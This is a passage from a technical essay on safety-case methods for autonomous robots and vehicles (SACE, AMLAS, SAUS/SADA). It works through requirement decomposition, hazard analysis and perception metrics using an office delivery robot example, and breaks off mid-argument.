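The safe operating concept (SOC) describes how the whole robot must behave. Engineers build the robot from sensors, software, motors and brakes, so they have to turn each requirement on the robot into requirements on its parts. The requirements at tier 0, the top level of the design, are the ones in the SOC.

Hawkins and colleagues use the controller of a self-driving car as an example. Tier 1 consists of sensing, a control block and actuation. At tier 2, sensing divides into parts such as cameras and laser sensors, and the control block divides into perception, decision and planning. Perception then divides into localisation, detection and prediction. The developer buys the cameras ready-made and does not need to divide them further, but the perception software needs another tier.

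Engineers repeat the same argument at every tier. For each safety requirement, they claim that the design addresses it (G5). They support this with evidence from the current tier (G8), with the same argument one tier further down (G9), or with both. They also claim that they have managed any hazardous failures that the design introduces (G6). Stages 4, 5 and 6 of SACE supply the patterns behind these claims:

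| Stage | Main claim at each tier | Supporting claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | G4.1: The engineers have adequately allocated, decomposed and interpreted the requirements from the tier above | This tier's requirements capture the intent of those above (G4.2), with a separate claim for each requirement above (G4.3) | Requirements justification report |
| 5 | G5.1: The design is sufficient to ensure that the system can meet this tier's requirements | The design decisions are appropriate (G5.2), the design process keeps out hazardous errors (G5.3), and the design is sufficiently free from them (G5.4) | Design justification and independent design review |
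| 6 | G6: The engineers have acceptably managed potentially hazardous failures | They have identified the failures correctly (G6.1) and mitigated each one appropriately (G6.2) | Safety analysis report, plus the new requirement, design justification or revised SOC |

### The stopping requirement at three tiers

The robot's stopping distance at 1.5 metres per second was 1.875 metres, assuming that it responds within 0.5 seconds and then slows at 1 metre per second squared. Its engineers could divide the work like this:

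| Tier | Part | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whole robot | At 1.5 m/s on a dry floor, stop at least 0.6 m short of a person standing 2.5 m ahead |
| 1 | Sensing | Scan the area up to 2.5 m ahead every 0.05 s |
| 1 | Control | Command a stop within 0.35 s of the first scan that includes the person |
| 1 | Braking | Begin to slow within 0.1 s of the command, then slow by at least 1 m/s² |
| 2 | Perception, within control | Report the person within 0.25 s of that scan |
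| 2 | Planning, within control | Command a stop within 0.1 s of the report |

The delays add up to 0.5 seconds, and the robot stops 0.625 metres from the person. That leaves a margin of 0.025 metres, which the robot covers in about 0.02 seconds at full speed. So the perception team can't decide on its own to take an extra tenth of a second, even if that would make its software more accurate.

Bought-in parts often force changes to such a budget. Suppose perception reports a person only after three scans in a row, to avoid false alarms, and the only affordable sensor scans every 0.1 seconds. The total response time rises to 0.65 seconds, and the robot stops 0.4 metres from the person. The engineers could speed up the planning software, lower the robot's top speed or choose another sensor. Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers may have to redefine the requirements at a tier several times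 because of such changes, provided they can still trace the requirements to the SOC.

### The semantic gap

The table accounts for every tenth of a second but doesn't define what counts as a person. Suppose the perception team writes a more detailed requirement to detect "adults who are standing or walking". The software could meet this requirement and still miss a technician kneeling at a floor socket. The building's owner would certainly want the robot to stop for the technician, but nobody specified that it should stop for people who are kneeling.

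Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this kind of difference the semantic gap. It lies between the functions people intend a system to have and the functions they specify. They give three causes:

- The surroundings are too complex and changeable to specify fully.
- The system is itself complex and unpredictable.
- The system takes over decisions that used to depend on human interpretation and judgement.

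Developers can use machine learning to train a system on examples of people without defining what a person is. Burton and colleagues argue that this does not close the gap, because the developers must then show that the learned behaviour matches the intention, which is hard without a full specification to compare it with.

The gap can widen at each tier. According to Hawkins and colleagues, a high-level requirement should in theory contain everything needed to judge the requirements below it, but in practice some of its meaning stays implicit. Later design decisions also require details that nobody could have included at the start. For example, the kneeling technician becomes a problem only when someone has to decide which shapes the software should recognise.

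SACE's test for the lower requirements needs tightening. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to check that a higher requirement "can be satisfied" if the team implements the lower ones correctly. This is too weak, because a robot with good brakes *can* stop in time even if its perception is unreliable. They also recommend a focus on the "semantic equivalence" of requirements at different tiers, which is too strong. The robot could meet the same stopping requirement with stronger brakes and a shorter detection range, so the lower requirements describe only one way to meet it. What the engineers need to show is an implication:

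A and R₁ and R₂ and … and Rₙ together imply R₀.

Here R₀ is the higher requirement, R₁ to Rₙ are the requirements on the parts, and A stands for the assumptions. For the robot, A would include a dry floor and a person whom the sensor can detect.

### Rich traceability

Engineers usually record which lower requirements come from which higher one, often in a database. Each link shows that someone believed two requirements were related, but not why. For example, the requirement about standing and walking adults would be correctly linked to the stopping requirement even though it is incomplete.

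Hawkins and colleagues therefore want an explanation of why the lower requirements are sufficient, and suggest that rich traceability, which Jeremy Dick described in 2002, could help. Engineers who use it write a "satisfaction argument" between the two levels. In a textbook example, a military vehicle must cross type 4A terrain. The lower requirements are power to all wheels, at least 25 centimetres of ground clearance and a weight of no more than 1.5 tonnes. A non-expert can't tell from the links alone whether these are enough. In the satisfaction argument, the engineers explain that 4A is soft, wet mud, and join the three requirements with "and" rather than "or" because the vehicle needs all of them.

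A fuller version of the argument includes domain knowledge, meaning facts or assumptions about the world. The mud can support half a tonne per axle, so a 1.5-tonne vehicle needs three axles. A reviewer can then see where the weight limit comes from and that it depends on the number of axles.

For the robot, the satisfaction argument might be that it will detect the person, command a stop and begin to brake within 0.5 seconds, and then decelerate at 1 metre per second squared or more. The domain knowledge might include "people in the corridor are upright" and "the loaded robot weighs no more than 40 kilograms". A facilities manager could object straight away to the assumption that people are upright.

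The second assumption might be true when the robot enters service but no longer be true a year later. If the owner starts sending heavier packages and the loaded robot weighs 50 kilograms, the same braking force slows it at only 0.8 metres per second squared. It then stops about 0.34 metres from the person, although no part has broken and nobody has changed the software. *Advanced Traceability* describes a similar problem on the New York underground in the 1970s. Trains had become heavier over the years and took longer to stop, but the signalling software still relied on the old stopping distance, and a series of accidents followed.

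With rich traceability, engineers could have recorded that distance and found every requirement that depended on it. They can't record an assumption they haven't noticed, but rich traceability is still much better than a bare link. SACE could reasonably require it for the most important requirements instead of mentioning it in a note.

### Robustness, fault tolerance and runtime monitoring

Once the requirements for a tier are set, engineers justify a design that can meet them. Stage 5 of SACE requires engineers to consider three kinds of protection.

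**Robustness** means that the system still works correctly when uncertain surroundings create adverse situations that nobody specifically anticipated. For example, low sun on a polished floor might make a robot's camera detect an object that isn't there. If the robot also has a laser sensor, it could check for the object before it stops and blocks the corridor.

**Fault tolerance** means that the system works correctly despite its own faults. Engineers anticipate these faults, so they can build in specific checks. For example, if a wheel sensor shows that the robot is stationary when a motion model predicts a speed of 1 metre per second, the software can switch to another wheel's sensor.

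**Runtime monitoring** means checking the system's behaviour against limits while it operates. A separate monitor might compare the robot's speed with the distance to the nearest object, and apply the brakes if the distance is too short for that speed. It could also record increases in the robot's stopping distance over several months, which might reveal worn brakes before they cause a collision.

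Designers often achieve robustness through redundancy, but a second copy of the same part may add very little. If one of two identical laser sensors has a loose cable, a robot can still use the other. But neither sensor will detect a glass wall if both beams pass through it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require diversity, for instance through separate development teams or different specifications. Diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. Two neural networks from different companies may still share a weakness if neither company's training images included glass walls.

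Even a small overlap in errors can make redundancy much less effective. Suppose three programs each give a wrong answer once in 1,000 cases, and the robot follows the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong together about three times in a million. If one in ten of each program's errors comes from a weakness that all three share, the majority is wrong about 100 times in a million. This kind of voting, called N-version programming, also gives no warning when all three programs agree on a wrong answer. A recovery block instead runs one program, tests its output and switches to an alternative if the test fails. It can catch a shared error only if engineers know what to test for.

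A monitor needs its own justified limits for a similar reason. If its designers use the braking figures for a dry floor, it will allow a speed of 1.5 metres per second when a person is 2.5 metres away, although the robot needs 3 metres to stop on a wet floor. If they assume that every floor is wet, the robot will stop needlessly and obstruct people. Hawkins and colleagues consider choosing these limits one of the biggest challenges of runtime monitoring, and refer engineers to the SOC and the hazardous scenarios for guidance.

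SACE also calls for the monitor to be independent of the parts it checks, but allows it to use the same inputs, which weakens the protection. If the robot's only laser sensor fails to detect a glass wall, a monitor that relies on that sensor will miss the wall too.

### Failures that the design introduces

A robot can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous. In Stage 6, engineers look for such failures in the design of each tier. Before choosing particular components, they can use HAZOP, the guide-word method described earlier. Later they can use failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the known ways a component fails. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus that uses cameras to judge its distance from the footpath. The cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight, so the bus might drive too close to pedestrians.

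HAZOP's standard guide words suit flow in a pipe better than a robot's perception. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) notes that the standard has no guide words for an automated vehicle's specific tasks. SACE reinterprets five of the standard words to apply to perception and suggests two new ones, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The office robot examples below are illustrative.

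| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Possible failure of the office robot |
|---|---|---|
| More | It detects more objects than are present | It reports two people instead of one, finds no way past and blocks the corridor |
| Less | It detects fewer objects than are present | It reports two people walking together as one, and steers into the other |
| As well as | It classifies an extra area as navigable | It treats the top of a staircase as corridor |
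| Part of | It detects only part of an object | It detects the foot of a leaning ladder but not the rungs above, and hits them |
| Other than | It classifies an object as something else | It reports a crouching child as a bag, so the robot doesn't expect the child to move |
| Intermittent | Its detection or classification comes and goes | It reports a person in some scans but not in others |
| Erroneous but credible | Its output is wrong but believable | It reports a person 1.5 m away as 2.5 m away |

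Intermittent detection is easy to overlook because average performance may seem acceptable. Burton and colleagues describe a classifier that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, therefore defines hazardous misperceptions as sequences of errors over several frames.

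The office robot's perception waits for three detections in a row. If it detects a person in every scan, three detections take 0.15 seconds, including the wait for the first scan. If it detects the person in only half the scans, at random, it needs 14 scans on average, or 0.7 seconds. In the extra 0.55 seconds, the robot travels about 0.8 metres and hits the person. A requirement to detect people in a given percentage of scans would not prevent this unless it also limited the gaps between detections.

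The "erroneous but credible" guide word covers errors that simple checks would miss. Software can easily reject a distance of minus 4 metres, but 2.5 metres is an ordinary reading. If the sensor reports 2.5 metres when the person is 1.5 metres away, the robot brakes as planned and hits them at about 0.9 metres per second. A second sensor of a different type might reveal the error.

The table is useful only if the analysts know the system well. Guiochet warns that the success of a HAZOP depends greatly on the analysts' ability and how well they work together, and that too many guide words can be as unhelpful as too few. An analyst who has never seen a robot lose track of a person between scans might write only "poor detection" beside "intermittent".

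### Following the glass wall back to the top

Hawkins and colleagues propose adding a sensor of a different type to detect the translucent walls that a laser sensor may miss. Engineers can also derive a new safety requirement or restrict where and how the robot operates. These measures often depend on each other.

Suppose the office robot's engineers add an ultrasonic sensor that detects glass from 1.2 metres away. They need a derived requirement for how perception combines the two sensors' readings. If both sensors must detect an object before perception reports it, the robot will still hit the glass. If either is enough, the robot will detect the glass but will also stop for either sensor's false alarms.

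Even with the right rule, a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second needs 1.875 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. At 1 metre per second it needs 1 metre and stops 0.2 metres short, so the engineers have to add a speed limit to the SOC. The limit would have to apply everywhere unless they had a reliable map of the building, in which case it could apply only near glass. However, a new partition would make the map wrong. The speed limit is a tier 0 requirement, although the engineers found the problem in a perception component two tiers below.

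SACE requires engineers to repeat the failure analysis after a design change, because the new part may introduce new failures. For example, a thick coat might absorb the signal from a new ultrasonic sensor. The instruction mentions only design changes, but a new speed limit deserves the same analysis, because a slower robot spends longer in front of each fire exit.

The Stage 6 pattern makes it easy to stop the safety analysis too soon, because it uses the same safety analysis report as evidence that the engineers identified the failures correctly (G6.1) and that the mitigations are sufficient (G6.5). If the engineers wrote the report before choosing the ultrasonic sensor and never updated it, the diagram would still look complete.

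### Whether the tiers add up to a safe system

Nancy Leveson, in the introduction to the *STPA Handbook*, challenges the whole approach of analysing a system in pieces and combining the results. She argues that it works only if:

- the parts operate independently;
- each part behaves the same alone as it does within the whole;
- there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions; and
- analysts can examine interactions in pairs.

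She thinks these assumptions held well enough for older electromechanical systems but often fail for systems that depend on software.

One of her examples concerns an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it slow down after landing but are dangerous in flight. Software prevented the pilots from using them until signs such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed showed that the aircraft had landed. On a very wet runway the wheels hydroplaned, so the software kept the reversers off and the aircraft ran off the end. In another example, a car rental company fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars on a moving ferry, and they then blocked the way off.

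The office robot could have a similar problem. Suppose it tips forward slightly when it brakes, so that its laser points at the floor instead of at the person ahead. The perception software discards readings from the floor, so the person disappears from the robot's belief state and the planning software releases the brakes. The robot levels out, detects the person again and brakes, now much closer. Tests of the individual parts missed this problem because the sensor was tested on a level stand and the brakes were tested without a sensor attached.

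The tier-by-tier argument is still logical. The robot stops in time if its parts meet their requirements inside the assembled robot and those requirements, together with true assumptions, imply the stopping requirement. In the tipping example, the unstated assumption that the robot stays level is false. In SACE's terms, the engineers were wrong about G4.3, the claim that the lower requirements capture the higher one. The dispute is therefore about whether engineers who examine requirements and components one at a time are likely to notice such a mistake, and Leveson has good reason to doubt that they are.

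Some evidence supports Leveson's view. SACE's description of the underlying safety process draws on the aircraft practice ARP 4754A. In *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) argue that ARP 4761, which covers the safety assessment of civil aircraft, has limited effectiveness for complex systems that rely on software. In *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016) applied STPA to part of a military helicopter's warning system. They found every hazard cause that an independent traditional analysis had found, and others involving design flaws, human behaviour and interactions between components. However, Leveson co-authored both papers, and a comparison by people with no stake in either method would be more convincing.

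This criticism applies less to SACE than to a method that considers only broken parts. Its users start with the behaviour of the whole system and look for decisions that are dangerous even when nothing has failed. Hawkins and colleagues also expect them to consider interactions between subsystems. But they recommend STPA only for conditions outside the operational domain. In Stage 6, where STPA could help most with interactions inside the design, they suggest HAZOP, failure modes and effects analysis and fault trees.

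SACE expects the underlying safety process to include a search for common cause failures. This would help with another of Leveson's examples, in which an aircraft battery malfunctioned and gave off smoke, and the same malfunction cut power to the valves that should have directed the smoke away from the cabin. A similar search might reveal that the office robot's planning software and its monitor run on the same computer, even though they are separate boxes on the logical diagram. It would be less likely to reveal the tipping problem, because no part fails. None of the patterns for Stages 4 to 6 includes a claim about common causes, so a project could complete all three without showing that anyone had looked for them.

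SACE's other safeguard is iteration, but engineers have to discover the tipping problem before they can correct the requirements. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) recommends causal models of the system and its environment, which would allow more rigorous claims about whether requirements are complete and consistent. A model that linked braking to the sensor's angle could expose the loop before anyone built the robot, if engineers thought to include that link.

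The most direct remedy is to change the rule that lets engineers support a requirement with evidence at its own tier, the argument for the tier below, or both. Read literally, this rule allows them to claim that the robot stops in time solely because its sensor, software and brakes each meet their own requirements. Hawkins and colleagues probably don't intend this, since they expect the underlying safety process to include verification at every level of integration. The pattern should still require evidence from the assembled robot for every tier 0 requirement, and a claim at each tier that the parts remain safe when they work together.

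## How the system argument connects to arguments for learned perception and control

The office robot's perception software has to report a person within 0.25 seconds of the first scan that includes them. Its developers will probably train that software on examples, so they cannot show that it is safe by reviewing its code line by line. SACE has no method of its own for assuring a learned component and says only that engineers "may" follow AMLAS, York's companion guidance on machine learning. The system argument therefore ends with the requirement, and a second argument has to show that the software meets it.

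*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage process in which, as in SACE, each stage has an argument pattern. In the first stage, engineers establish what the component must do for the system to be safe. The other stages cover the learned model's requirements, data, training, verification and installation in the real system.

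### The claim that joins the two arguments

Engineers begin AMLAS with four inputs, which a SACE project should already have:

- the system's safety requirements, from the safe operating concept (SOC) and the tiers above;
- a description of the operating environment, which is the operational domain model (ODM);
- a description of the system and its architecture, from the design at the current tier; and
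- a description of the component's role and interfaces, from the same design.

They use these to decide which safety requirements the component must meet. For the robot, one requirement might be to report any person in the corridor ahead by the time they are 2.5 metres away. This requirement does not yet depend on machine learning, and a laser sensor with hand-written rules could also meet it.

The AMLAS argument then starts from this claim, slightly reworded:

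- AMLAS G1.1: The machine learning component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.
  - Assumption A1.1: The system safety process has correctly identified those requirements.
  - Strategy S1.1: Argue over the development and the deployment of the component.

The two arguments connect at G1.1 and A1.1. The system team needs G1.1 to show that the perception software does its job. The component team needs A1.1 because software that reports every person at 2.5 metres is no use if the robot needs 3 metres to stop. AMLAS leaves A1.1 unsupported and states that the system safety case should justify it. In SACE, that justification belongs under G4.1 to G4.3, the claims that each tier's requirements capture the intent of those above.

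The two arguments can still leave a step unjustified, because SACE's fourth stage and AMLAS's first both include allocating requirements to the component. Suppose the system team asks for a robot that stops in time, and the component team calculates that this means 2.5 metres. The SACE argument might then cover only the higher-level requirements, while the AMLAS argument assumes that the calculation is right. The system team can avoid this by making a G4.3 claim about the exact requirement that appears in the AMLAS argument.

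SACE's diagrams do not show where the AMLAS claim attaches. The pattern for evidence at a given tier has branches for testing and formal verification, but none for the training data or the training process. The simplest solution is to place AMLAS G1.1 under each instance of SACE's G5, the claim that the design addresses one of the component's requirements. Habli and colleagues later explicitly linked the two sets of patterns through the AMLAS scoping argument. However, they reworded the claim to refer to the machine learning *model*, whereas an AMLAS component also includes the hardware and software that run the model.

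*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle computer that needs a lightweight software library, which stores a neural network's weights at lower precision. The installed network may perform worse than the one the developers trained, so a claim about the trained model would not be enough.

Anyone who joins the two documents will also have to relabel them, because artefact H is different in each. In SACE it is the finished argument for G1.1, the claim that the operating context is complete and correct, while in AMLAS it is the set of machine learning safety requirements.

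### What each team needs from the other

Hawkins explains in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* that SACE "sits above" AMLAS. Requirements pass from SACE to AMLAS and a claim comes back, but the teams have to exchange more than that. The table compares what they need with what the SACE text covers.

| Who supplies it | What they supply | What SACE states |
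|---|---|---|
| System team | Safety requirements on the component | Required, with traceability to the SOC |
| System team | A limit on the component's share of the risk | Left to the user |
| System team | The operating environment | An ODM is required; which parts to hand over is left to the user |
| System team | The architecture, including other sensors and backups | Required at each tier |
| System team | Reasons to think the requirements are right | Required under G4.1 to G4.3 |
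| Component team | An argued claim that the component meets its requirements | AMLAS is optional; where to attach the claim is left to the user |
| Component team | Conditions in which the component performs badly | Engineers must consider known limitations, but the source is left to the user |
| Component team | Assumptions about hardware and sensor inputs | Left to the user |
| Component team | A warning that it cannot meet a requirement | Covered by the general advice to revise requirements |
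| Component team | What someone must monitor after deployment | Outside SACE's scope |

The missing risk limit causes the most difficulty. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues expect the system safety requirements to include explicit criteria for acceptable risk. If the building's owner accepts one collision in 10,000 encounters, the engineers have to divide that allowance among perception, planning and braking, and neither document explains how. McDermid and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach doesn't specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. The component team could support a claim with thorough testing or very little, and the claim would fit the same place in the diagram either way.

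Information from the component team can also change the system's list of hazards. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed hazardous conditions that the design work had not identified. In one example, the system correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A test of classification alone would count that result as a success. The new conditions led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis, which in a SACE project would mean reopening the second stage.

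In 2025, Paterson and colleagues at York wrote that AMLAS has to be combined with guidance on the wider system, such as SACE. They were still using research case studies to evaluate how AMLAS fits within a system safety case.

### SAUS and SADA

The component team needs requirements specific enough to train and test against. McDermid and colleagues describe two processes that bridge the gap between SACE and AMLAS by deriving such requirements:

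- **Safety assurance of understanding in autonomous systems (SAUS)** is for sensing and understanding. Engineers look for errors in the system's world model, meaning its measurements and what it infers from them, that could lead to a hazardous decision. They use a modified form of HAZOP, the guide-word method, that takes account of poor sensing conditions and the typical faults of learned models.
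- **Safety assurance of decision-making in autonomous systems (SADA)** is for deciding and acting. Engineers look for decisions that would be undesirable even if the world model were perfect. SADA includes Decision Safety Analysis, the method behind SACE's second stage.

For the robot, SAUS might show that a person could be missing from the world model or appear in it as a bag. This could lead to a requirement to report people by the time they are 2.5 metres away, with a limit on the error in the reported distance. SADA assumes that the world model has every person and wall in the right place. The robot might still choose to wait across a fire exit, so SADA could lead to a requirement on where it may stop.

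The division gives each team a manageable question, but some hazards depend on both answers. Suppose the perception requirement allows distances to be up to 0.3 metres too long, and the planning software starts to brake when the reported distance is 2.5 metres. The person may really be 2.2 metres away. The robot needs 1.875 metres to stop, so it would stop 0.325 metres from them instead of the required 0.6. Perception has met its requirement, and planning would be correct with a perfect world model. The engineers have to tell the planning team the permitted perception error and require the software to brake earlier.

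Planning also has to handle uncertainty that perception reports, such as when it detects a person in only one scan out of three. An analysis that assumes a perfect world model does not cover this case. McDermid and colleagues mention formal methods for designing controllers that operate under uncertainty as part of SADA, so they intend the work to go beyond this assumption.

Neither SAUS nor SADA appears to have a manual like those for SACE and AMLAS. For SAUS, McDermid and colleagues refer readers only to a 2022 paper on perception by Molloy and McDermid, and for SADA only to a 2022 paper on decisions by Osborne and colleagues. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Guidance* page lists SACE, AMLAS and an online Body of Knowledge, but not SAUS or SADA. The page still carries the programme's old name, so it may be out of date. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's page *Assurance of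 Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* offers a manual, a software tool and three published case studies.

SACE's July 2026 revision cites neither of the 2022 papers, but it includes a decision analysis and guide words for perception, so engineers can use parts of both processes through SACE. They still have to work out for themselves how to turn the results into requirements for AMLAS.

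### From a safety requirement to a score

The second stage of AMLAS translates the component's requirements into terms that suit a learned model. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a car's stop-sign detector. They start with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames will show each one, and how many detections the decision-making software needs before it stops the car. Without giving figures for these steps, they arrive at three requirements:

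- The detector shall detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- The chance of detecting a stop sign that does not exist shall be below 1% in each frame.
- The detector shall place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Finally, they turn all three into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a common measure that combines how many real signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes fit the signs. The detector must reach this score across varying levels of rain, fog, glare, lighting, sign damage and partial obstruction.

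The translation loses important information about how errors are distributed across signs. Suppose a test includes 1,000 stop signs, each visible in 40 frames. One detector misses each sign in two of its 40 frames. Another detects 950 signs in every frame and never detects the other 50. Both are right in 95% of frames, so they could get similar scores if they are equally good in other respects. A car with the first detector could stop at every sign, but a car with the second would drive through 50 of them.

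The first requirement might exclude the second detector, if "any stop sign" means that the 95% applies to each sign separately. The score is an average over the whole test, so it does not show whether a detector meets the requirement for each sign. Paterson and colleagues say developers have to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three requirements, and they list the choice of precise safety metrics among the open questions for AMLAS.

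The limit on false detections also relies on other software. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate would produce about six false detections a minute, so the car's other software would have to ignore detections that last only a frame or two. This would not help with an advertisement that resembles a stop sign in every frame.

### From frames to encounters

The same problem is more serious when the robot meets a person. Suppose its perception software can first detect someone 6 metres away and must report them by the time they are 2.5 metres away. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot covers the 3.5 metres between those points in about 2.33 seconds. If its sensor produces ten frames a second, the software has about 23 chances to detect a person who is standing still.

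If the detector misses the person in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing them in all 23 frames is 0.1²³, or 10⁻²³. At 500 encounters a day, the robot would not be expected to miss anyone in the lifetime of the universe. This calculation makes a fairly mediocre detector look overwhelmingly safe.

However, the assumption of independence is wrong, because the robot moves only 15 centimetres between frames and receives almost the same picture each time. If the software misses a technician because they are kneeling, it will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later. If one person in 1,000 is invisible to the software in every frame, the risk of missing someone is about 10⁻³ per encounter, or one person every two days at 500 encounters a day. Many of them would step out of the way, but the robot's safety should not depend on it.

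More generally, let *m* be the proportion of frames in which the software misses a particular person. Even if its misses for that person are independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing a randomly chosen person throughout the encounter is the average of *m*²³, not the 23rd power of the average *m*. The table shows how much these two values differ.

| How the misses are distributed | Average miss rate per frame | Chance of missing a person in all 23 frames |
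|---|---|---|
| 10% of frames for everyone | 10% | 1 in 10²³ |
| Half the frames for one person in five, none for the rest | 10% | About 1 in 42 million |
| Every frame for one person in 1,000, 10% of frames for the rest | 10.09% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Every frame for one person in ten, none for the rest | 10% | 1 in 10 |

Accuracy per frame therefore cannot support the system's claim by itself. Four detectors with almost the same accuracy have risks that range from negligible to intolerable. Reducing the average miss rate may not help either. If the developers halve the miss rate for ordinary people in the third row, the average falls to about 5.1%, but the robot still misses one person in 1,000, and doubling the sensor's frame rate would not change that.

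If a robot waits for three detections in a row before reporting, the chance that 23 frames contain no such run is about two in a million, not 10⁻²³, even with independent misses. This risk is still small, but the calculation also depends on the rule that turns detections into a report.

The system team should therefore allocate a requirement in terms of encounters, for example that the software reports at least 9,999 out of 10,000 people before they come within 2.5 metres. It should also set limits for groups such as children and wheelchair users, since the average could be good even if the risk to a few people is high. Such a requirement fits the AMLAS process, which lets its users choose the measure.

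The component team would then need to count people as well as frames. A million frames of the same 20 colleagues would provide very little evidence of how often the software misses somebody entirely. Frames of one person should not appear in both the training data and the verification data, because the software might perform well on that person only as a result of having trained on them. AMLAS requires verification to be independent of development, which here means separating the data by person and, ideally, by building.

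### Learned control

Developers can also train software to choose actions, such as how to steer or how much medication to give. Each decision changes the situation for the next one, so the safety claim must cover the whole loop of controller, machine and surroundings. Accuracy on separate decisions is even less informative about safety than accuracy on separate frames.

Take a robot that should follow the centre line of a corridor. Let *x* be its distance from the line in centimetres. Every tenth of a second, the new distance is

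*x*′ = *kx* + *b*,

where *b* is a small steering error of 1 centimetre and *k* depends on how the controller responds when it is already off the line. If it corrects a tenth of the distance at each step, *k* is 0.9 and the robot settles about 10 centimetres from the line. If it steers slightly further away, so that *k* is 1.02, the robot is about 85 centimetres from the line after five seconds and may have hit the wall.

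In recordings of a robot that is always on the centre line, *x* is zero and both controllers make the same error of 1 centimetre, so a test on those recordings could not distinguish them. The difference appears only when the controller's own steering determines where the robot goes next.

A medical example shows the limits of recorded data. Habli and colleagues describe a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns a strategy from rewards and penalties. The system recommended sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made such changes in only 3% of the same cases. After the developers added the relative change in dose to the model's inputs and penalised large changes during training, the system recommended sudden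 changes in 8% of cases.

This is a good example of tracing a hazard from the system down to the training method. It is weaker evidence of patient safety, because the evaluation used existing cases. Following the modified system's advice would have changed patients' blood pressure, which might have changed the next recommendation. The penalty also discourages sudden changes but doesn't prevent them. A firm limit on each change would, but it could delay treatment that a patient needs, since clinicians sometimes made large changes themselves.

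York's documents differ on how far AMLAS covers reinforcement learning. Habli and colleagues include reinforcement learning in the part of their argument based on AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues, writing in the same year, say that AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train models on labelled examples, and that extending it to reinforcement learning needs more work. A team with a learned controller can still use AMLAS to trace its requirements and organise its evidence, but it has to make its own argument about closed-loop behaviour.

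### What a proof about a controller adds

For a simple controller, engineers may be able to prove that the loop stays safe. Suppose they show that the robot's network corrects at least a tenth of any distance up to 10 centimetres without overshooting, and that the steering error never exceeds 1 centimetre. If the robot starts within 10 centimetres of the line, it will be at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 centimetres away after one step. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the robot never goes further than 10 centimetres from the line.

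This proof covers every position in the range and a journey of any length, which no set of tests could do. It also depends on several things that the proof itself does not establish:

- The steering error stays within its limit. If a wet floor doubles it to 2 centimetres, the robot could drift 20 centimetres from the line.
- The controller receives the correct position. If perception can be wrong by 3 centimetres, the guaranteed limit rises from 10 to 13.
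- The installed network behaves like the one in the proof, and responds every tenth of a second.
- Staying near the centre line is the right property. The robot could satisfy it perfectly and still drive into someone standing there.

The second assumption depends on learned perception. Its developers might show that the position is accurate to within 3 centimetres in 99.9% of frames, but the proof assumes this accuracy in every frame. At ten frames a second, the other 0.1% is one bad frame every 100 seconds on average. One bad frame may do little harm, but three seconds of them beside a glass wall could send the robot into it. The system argument therefore has to combine the proof with a statistical claim about perception, and cover what the robot does when the assumption fails.

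A proof is much easier for a controller that receives a few numbers than for one that receives images, because a single high-definition frame contains more than six million values. Paterson and colleagues say that current formal techniques do not scale to many of the networks used in industry. In their stop-sign example, they propose a more limited proof that fog below a certain density will not change the classification of any image in the verification set. This would be useful evidence about fog, but it would not cover images outside that set or show that the car stops.

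### End-to-end and vision-language-action models

The robot described so far has separate software for perception and planning. An end-to-end driving model may instead be a single network that turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. A vision-language-action model also accepts instructions in ordinary language. Examples from 2025 include Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics for robots and Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 for cars. Such a model may have neither a separate part that lists people and objects nor one that makes decisions from that list.

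This removes the boundary that SAUS and SADA rely on. Engineers cannot examine errors in a world model they cannot find, or work out what the system would do if that model were perfect. For the office robot, the separate requirements to report a person within 0.25 seconds and command a stop within another 0.1 seconds no longer apply to identifiable parts. The engineers can allocate only the combined requirement to command a stop within 0.35 seconds of the first scan that includes the person.

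Using a single learned component for both perception and planning has one advantage, because engineers can make a mistake each time they divide a requirement between components. With only one component, there could be no mismatch between one component's permitted distance error and another's braking distance. But AMLAS G1.1 then becomes almost as broad as the claim that the whole robot is safe. The component team would have to test complete encounters and could no longer rely on separate evidence that perception works and that planning works.

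One could argue that SACE does not need a world model, because its hazardous scenarios leave out the system's belief state. An observer can tell that a car entered a roundabout in front of a cyclist without knowing whether the car's software detected the cyclist. The same hazardous scenarios and SOC can apply to a car with separate components and to one with a single network.

This reply is right about the upper part of the argument, and it is a real strength of SACE. It does not rescue the parts of the method that explain failures or prevent them inside the design:

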